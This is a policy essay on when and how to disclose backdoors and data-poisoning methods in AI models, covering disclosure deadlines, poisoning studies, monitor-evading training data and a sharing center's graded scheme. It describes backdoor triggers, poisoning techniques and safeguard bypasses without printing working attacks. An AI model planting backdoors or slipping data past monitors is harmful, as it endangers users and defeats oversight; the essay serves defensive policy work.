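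An AI-ISAC could reasonably maintain the list, because its analysts would already be checking reports. It could also apply to become a CVE numbering authority, since the program admits organizations that coordinate the handling of flaws. It could then reserve a number for the "heron ledger" backdoor, use that number in confidential warnings, and publish the record later. But authorities can't assign CVE numbers to flaws they expect to keep secret, so the center would need its own numbers for backdoors its members never intend to make public.

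## When to publish a backdoor technique

Most backdoors shouldn't stay secret forever. Customers need to know which models to stop using, and researchers can't defend against a method they have never heard of. But publishing too early gives attackers a working method while everyone is still exposed. The right moment depends on what a report would reveal:

- one compromised model or dataset, such as the "heron ledger" coding assistant;
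- a weakness in one company's process, such as a data filter that misses a certain kind of poisoned text;
- a general method of poisoning, which works on many models no matter who trains them.

The developer of a compromised model can repair or withdraw it, and a company with a leaky filter can change the filter, but no single company can fix a general backdoor method because nobody owns it.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

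A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor first and publishes once the vendor has had enough time to fix it. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces it back about 30 years. The length of the wait is mostly a matter of custom. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts a vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

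*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, explains why a deadline helps. The vendor pays for the patch, but its customers suffer most of the losses from an attack, so the vendor tends to release the patch later than would be best overall. A public body can hurry the vendor by setting a date for publishing the flaw. If the date is too early, attackers learn of the flaw before there is a patch. The best deadline is shorter when some customers can protect themselves without the patch, although customers who can't may then be worse off.

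A compromised model fits this pattern fairly well. The coding assistant's developer might need months to retrain it, and Musser and colleagues note that retraining to remove a weakness can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. But the developer runs the assistant on its own servers, so it could start removing "heron ledger" from customers' files within days. The deadline should apply to this temporary protection, with more time allowed for retraining. If the developer keeps records of customers' requests, it can also find the customers whose files contain the phrase and warn them privately.

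If the developer had published the model's weights, nobody could install a filter for everyone. Thousands of companies would have to protect their own copies, and they couldn't start until they knew about the backdoor. This is a reason to publish sooner for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

Publishing a trigger is more dangerous when strangers can benefit from using it. A stranger who types the trigger "heron ledger" only gets a bad login page in their own program. But a phrase that switches off a model's safety rules is useful to anyone who reads it, so a hosted model's developer should block the phrase before anyone publishes it.

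A weak filter at one company is easier to handle. The company changes the filter and rechecks its recent data, and others can then learn from the mistake.

Coordinated disclosure suits a general method much less well. The researcher would have to notify every developer, including small and foreign ones, and a repair by one wouldn't protect another's customers. The deadline would also put less pressure on each developer. A software vendor has reason to meet a deadline because publication before the patch would hurt that vendor, but when a hundred developers share a problem, each can wait for another to solve it.

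### What decides whether secrecy helps

The legal scholar Peter Swire compared computer security with military defense in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) summarize his argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. An army keeps the location of its land mines secret because outsiders can teach it little about them. Software makers gain less from secrecy because software flaws are hard to hide and programmers who learn about them can fix them. Swire also stressed that attacks on software can be repeated. A hidden trap may work on the first person who walks into it, but an attacker who can probe a program thousands of times will eventually learn how it is defended.

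By this reasoning, secrecy protects a developer's private data filter better than it protects most software. An attacker can test poisoned text against a public filtering tool in seconds. Without a copy of the filter, the attacker has to publish the text, wait months for the next model, and, if the attempt fails, guess why.

Shevlane and Dafoe object that AI researchers borrowed their arguments for openness from software security, where a patch often takes only weeks to write and spreads automatically. Other fields have no such quick fix. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software.

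They list many considerations, and the table applies four of them to backdoors.

| Consideration | Compromised model or dataset | One company's weak filter | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could other attackers find it themselves? | They might stumble on the trigger | Yes, if they can test text against the filter | Yes, if they have skilled AI researchers |
| Is there a defense? | Usually: block the trigger, skip the pages or withdraw the model | Yes: change the filter | Perhaps a partial one |
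| How much detail does the defense need? | The trigger or the pages' addresses | Examples that get through | A general warning to begin with, then working examples for tests |
| Who has to act? | The developer and its customers | One company | Every developer |

The decision to publish depends partly on how likely attackers are to discover the technique themselves. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers find a new poisoning method. If they publish it, attackers can use it immediately, but more people work on a defense, which is ready in three months. If they tell only a few developers, the defense takes six months, and each month there is a 5% chance that attackers discover the method. Attackers would then have about one month to use it before the defense is ready, on average, compared with three months if it is published. If the monthly chance of discovery is 20%, that average rises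 to about three months, the same as with publication.

If nobody can find a defense, publishing the technique lets attackers use it for all 24 months of a two-year period. Keeping it secret, with a 5% chance of rediscovery each month, reduces that to about ten and a half months on average. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when no defense is in sight, but that is also when having more researchers work on the problem would help most.

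This calculation treats all attackers as one group, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication helps some much more than others. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the method but not to discover it. The calculation also ignores developers outside the small group, who would still be exposed after six months unless somebody gave them the defense.

Researchers often justify publication by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 language models because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University recreated and released a version, partly to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think each researcher should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A sharing center could help teams coordinate, because one team has little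 reason to wait if it expects another to publish.

### Three poisoning studies

Souly and colleagues published their finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model without offering a complete defense. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, which took part in the research, wanted to raise awareness and encourage others to protect their models. Anthropic, another participant, gave a fuller explanation. It acknowledged that publication might encourage attackers but expected defenders to gain more, for these reasons:

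- The hard part for attackers is getting text into a training set, not knowing how many documents they need. Someone who could be sure of placing one web page could simply make it longer.
- Developers might not defend against an attack that they thought was impossible.
- Attackers have to choose their poisoned text before developers inspect the data and the finished model, so developers who know about the threat can adapt to it.

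The first reason is convincing when the attacker controls a single page. But an attacker who can publish on hundreds of sites may learn that the attack is feasible, which is more useful to know. The third reason depends on developers finding the poison when they look for it, and detectors have not worked well enough on large language models to be relied on.

The second reason is the best of the three. Every developer needed to hear that a tiny share of poisoned text can be dangerous, and a single number was enough to convey this. In the main experiment, the models learned only to produce gibberish, which gives an attacker little to copy. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers improved their defenses as a result, or whether more attackers tried poisoning models.

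Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues faced a harder decision with *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which found that poisoned data with little or no effect by itself can create a backdoor once mixed with certain clean data. They acknowledge that this could help attackers design poison that is hard to detect. They published anyway because the effect can also occur naturally and because understanding it can improve checks on training data. Their experiments used small models and mostly harmless behavior, such as answering in German.

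If developers can create such a backdoor by accident, keeping the technique secret won't protect them. They don't need much detail to respond, since they mainly need to know to test a dataset together with the data it will be combined with. Analysts at a sharing center need to know this too, because they could otherwise test a poisoned dataset alone and declare it safe.

It is less clear that Clarke and colleagues needed to release their code, since they had not tested any defense. But withholding it might have made little difference. To check that their descriptions were complete, they had Anthropic's model Claude reproduce all their results using only the descriptions of the experiments and the results. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe could reasonably expect a paper without code to be harder for less capable attackers to use. That protection is much weaker if an attacker can ask an AI model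 to write the code.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of training data that looks harmless to a monitor but makes a small model misbehave, and suggests using such examples to test and improve monitors. Publishing the finding and publishing the examples should be separate decisions. Every developer should know that monitors can miss this kind of data, but only people who build or test monitors need the examples.

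### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, with much more at stake. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The full papers would go only to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them.

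No system existed for sharing the full papers only with people approved to see them. Governments would have had to agree on who qualified, how to keep the papers secure and how to comply with export laws. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that such a system would be difficult to set up quickly, and they favored publishing the full papers after a delay. In March, the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, supporting publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals had published both by the end of June.

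Details that could help someone make a dangerous virus could also help health officials identify which mutations to look for in wild strains. Poisoning research has the same difficulty, because researchers need working examples of poisoned data to test a detector properly. The comparison is limited because a developer can withdraw a backdoored model in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a virus.

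The most useful lesson for a sharing center is to recruit and vet outside researchers before it receives a method that only they should see. The advisory board wanted to share the details with a limited group, but no such group existed, so it had to choose between sharing them with everyone and sharing them with almost no one.

### Two decisions about cryptography

AI companies have made both choices in the past six months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication put nobody in immediate danger.

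On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about more sensitive discoveries. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

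There is a good case for withholding the methods, because defenders don't need them. Newer standards use different mathematics that doesn't share the old standards' weaknesses, so a bank can switch without knowing what those weaknesses are. But switching takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their plans by several years and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

The secret may not last that long. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, and they point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones. Secrecy can give defenders a head start, but they shouldn't plan on the secret lasting indefinitely.

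Withholding so much also did harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a "messy and confusing" process that left people to speculate. Some feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. On December 2, three days before the companies published their reassurance, the National Security Agency had urged a faster switch. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

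A partial disclosure works better if the first announcement makes clear who is affected, how urgent the problem is and what to do about it. If a center announced only that a popular coding assistant had a backdoor, customers would distrust unaffected assistants too. If it named the product and the affected versions, it could still withhold the trigger and cause much less confusion.

The companies' approach would be harder to copy for a general poisoning method. Developers couldn't avoid the method by switching to a newer way of training, so at least some of them would need to learn how it works.

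### Ways to report flaws in AI

Someone who discovers a poisoning method today may not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The reporting forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered only each company's own products, so a researcher whose method worked on all three companies' models would have to report it three times.

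Several proposals would make this easier. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* would extend the software industry's disclosure custom to flaws in AI models and have an independent panel settle disputes. The panel could decide, for example, whether a shortcut a model learned by accident counts as a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard reports, legal protection for outside researchers, and a shared way to send each report to every affected company.

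*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination center might route reports. Organizations would subscribe to tags, so Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. Tags would work well for a compromised model, because you can tell from its name who needs the report. A general method would need a tag that every developer followed, and the smallest developers might not know that it existed.

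FLARE-AI is an open-source form with six required questions. A reporter can fill it in once and send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, or download it without sending it. Longpre and colleagues built it with advice from many of the likely recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said they need to know the model's name, which version the reporter used, and whether it ran on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product.

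Sending one report to many places helps with most flaws, but it is risky for a working poisoning method. Some incident databases are public, and each additional recipient could leak the method. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 40% with 50. For these reports, the form could send a short notice to everyone and the full method only to the sharing center.

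Outside researchers also need protection from the companies whose models they test. To look for a backdoor in a hosted model, a researcher may have to send thousands of strange prompts, including requests for harmful content. This can violate the developer's terms of service, so the developer could close the account or threaten to sue. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends a safe harbor for researchers who follow good-faith rules. A developer could promise this in its terms without waiting for a new law.

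The safe harbor for poisoning research should have a limit. A researcher who poisons a private copy of a model harms nobody else, but one who plants harmful text on the public web to see which models learn it can't control who collects the text. The safe harbor could cover tests of existing models and experiments on private copies, but exclude planting poison in public data without the consent of the developers likely to collect it. It would not cover the text that reportedly got users past the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1.

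### Who would get what, and when

A sharing center could combine these ideas in a graded scheme like the one below. Each row shows what one group would receive. The periods run from the day the center receives the report and are starting points to adjust with experience.

| Recipient | Compromised model or dataset | One company's weak process | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected developers | Everything, immediately | Everything, immediately | A test or filter as soon as one exists; the method itself for those who must build defenses |
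| Sharing center | Addresses of poisoned pages immediately; the trigger once the developer can block it, or after 14 days | The type of weakness, without the company's name, after 30 days | Everything, immediately |
| Vetted researchers | The trigger and access to the model after 30 days, to check the repair | Examples that got past the old defense, after the repair | The method and working examples after 30 days |
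| Public | Affected versions and advice as soon as customers can act; the remaining details after 90 days | A summary after 90 days | A warning and advice after 30 days; the method after 180 days |

If attackers are already using a backdoor, the center should tell customers the same day, because the people most likely to misuse it already know about it.

A panel could extend a deadline by 90 days at a time if there was still no defense. Each extension would need a new vote, and without one the center would publish the method, so a busy panel couldn't keep it secret for years by failing to make a decision.

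The center would also have to check that a public warning doesn't reveal the method. Clarke and colleagues' use of Claude suggests a way to do this. Before publishing the warning, analysts could give it to a capable AI model on a secure computer and ask the model to reconstruct the method. If the model succeeds, the warning reveals too much. A failure wouldn't prove that the warning is safe, because a better model or a patient attacker might still succeed.

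Under this scheme, the 250-document result would have been made public within a month, because the number itself was the warning. Clarke and colleagues' advice to test datasets together would have been released just as quickly, but their code could have waited up to six months while vetted researchers tried to build a defense. The scheme would be voluntary, so a university team could still publish immediately. The center would have to give researchers a reason to wait, such as access to models they couldn't otherwise test and public credit for discovering the method first.

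### Incumbents and delay

The scheme could favor the largest AI companies. They have the staff to take part in a center and would probably be the first to receive a general method, because they could do the most to build a defense. They could then protect their own models for months while smaller competitors remained exposed. They might also press for extensions when a method made their products look bad.

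The center could reduce this advantage by giving every developer, member or not, a new test or filter on the same day. It could also keep employees of AI developers from holding a majority on the panel. Neither step would remove the problem entirely. A small developer would have to trust a filter without knowing what it was meant to catch, and an attacker could study the same filter to work out the method. Shevlane and Dafoe note that attackers can sometimes use knowledge meant for defense in this way. A center that wants to protect small developers therefore has to accept some risk of revealing the method early.

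Secrecy could also slow the search for defenses, because a vetted list of readers will always leave out some people who could have helped, such as a graduate student with a good idea. One of the students who copied GPT-2 complained that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, when software researchers often wait only about one month.

Whether six months is too long depends mostly on how quickly others would discover the same method. If attackers have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, there is about a 26% chance that they will have it before the 180 days are over. If the monthly chance is 20%, that rises to about 74%, and the waiting period mainly keeps the method from defenders. A center would rarely know the true rate, but it would get some evidence whenever two teams reported the same method separately, and it could automatically shorten the deadline when that happened.
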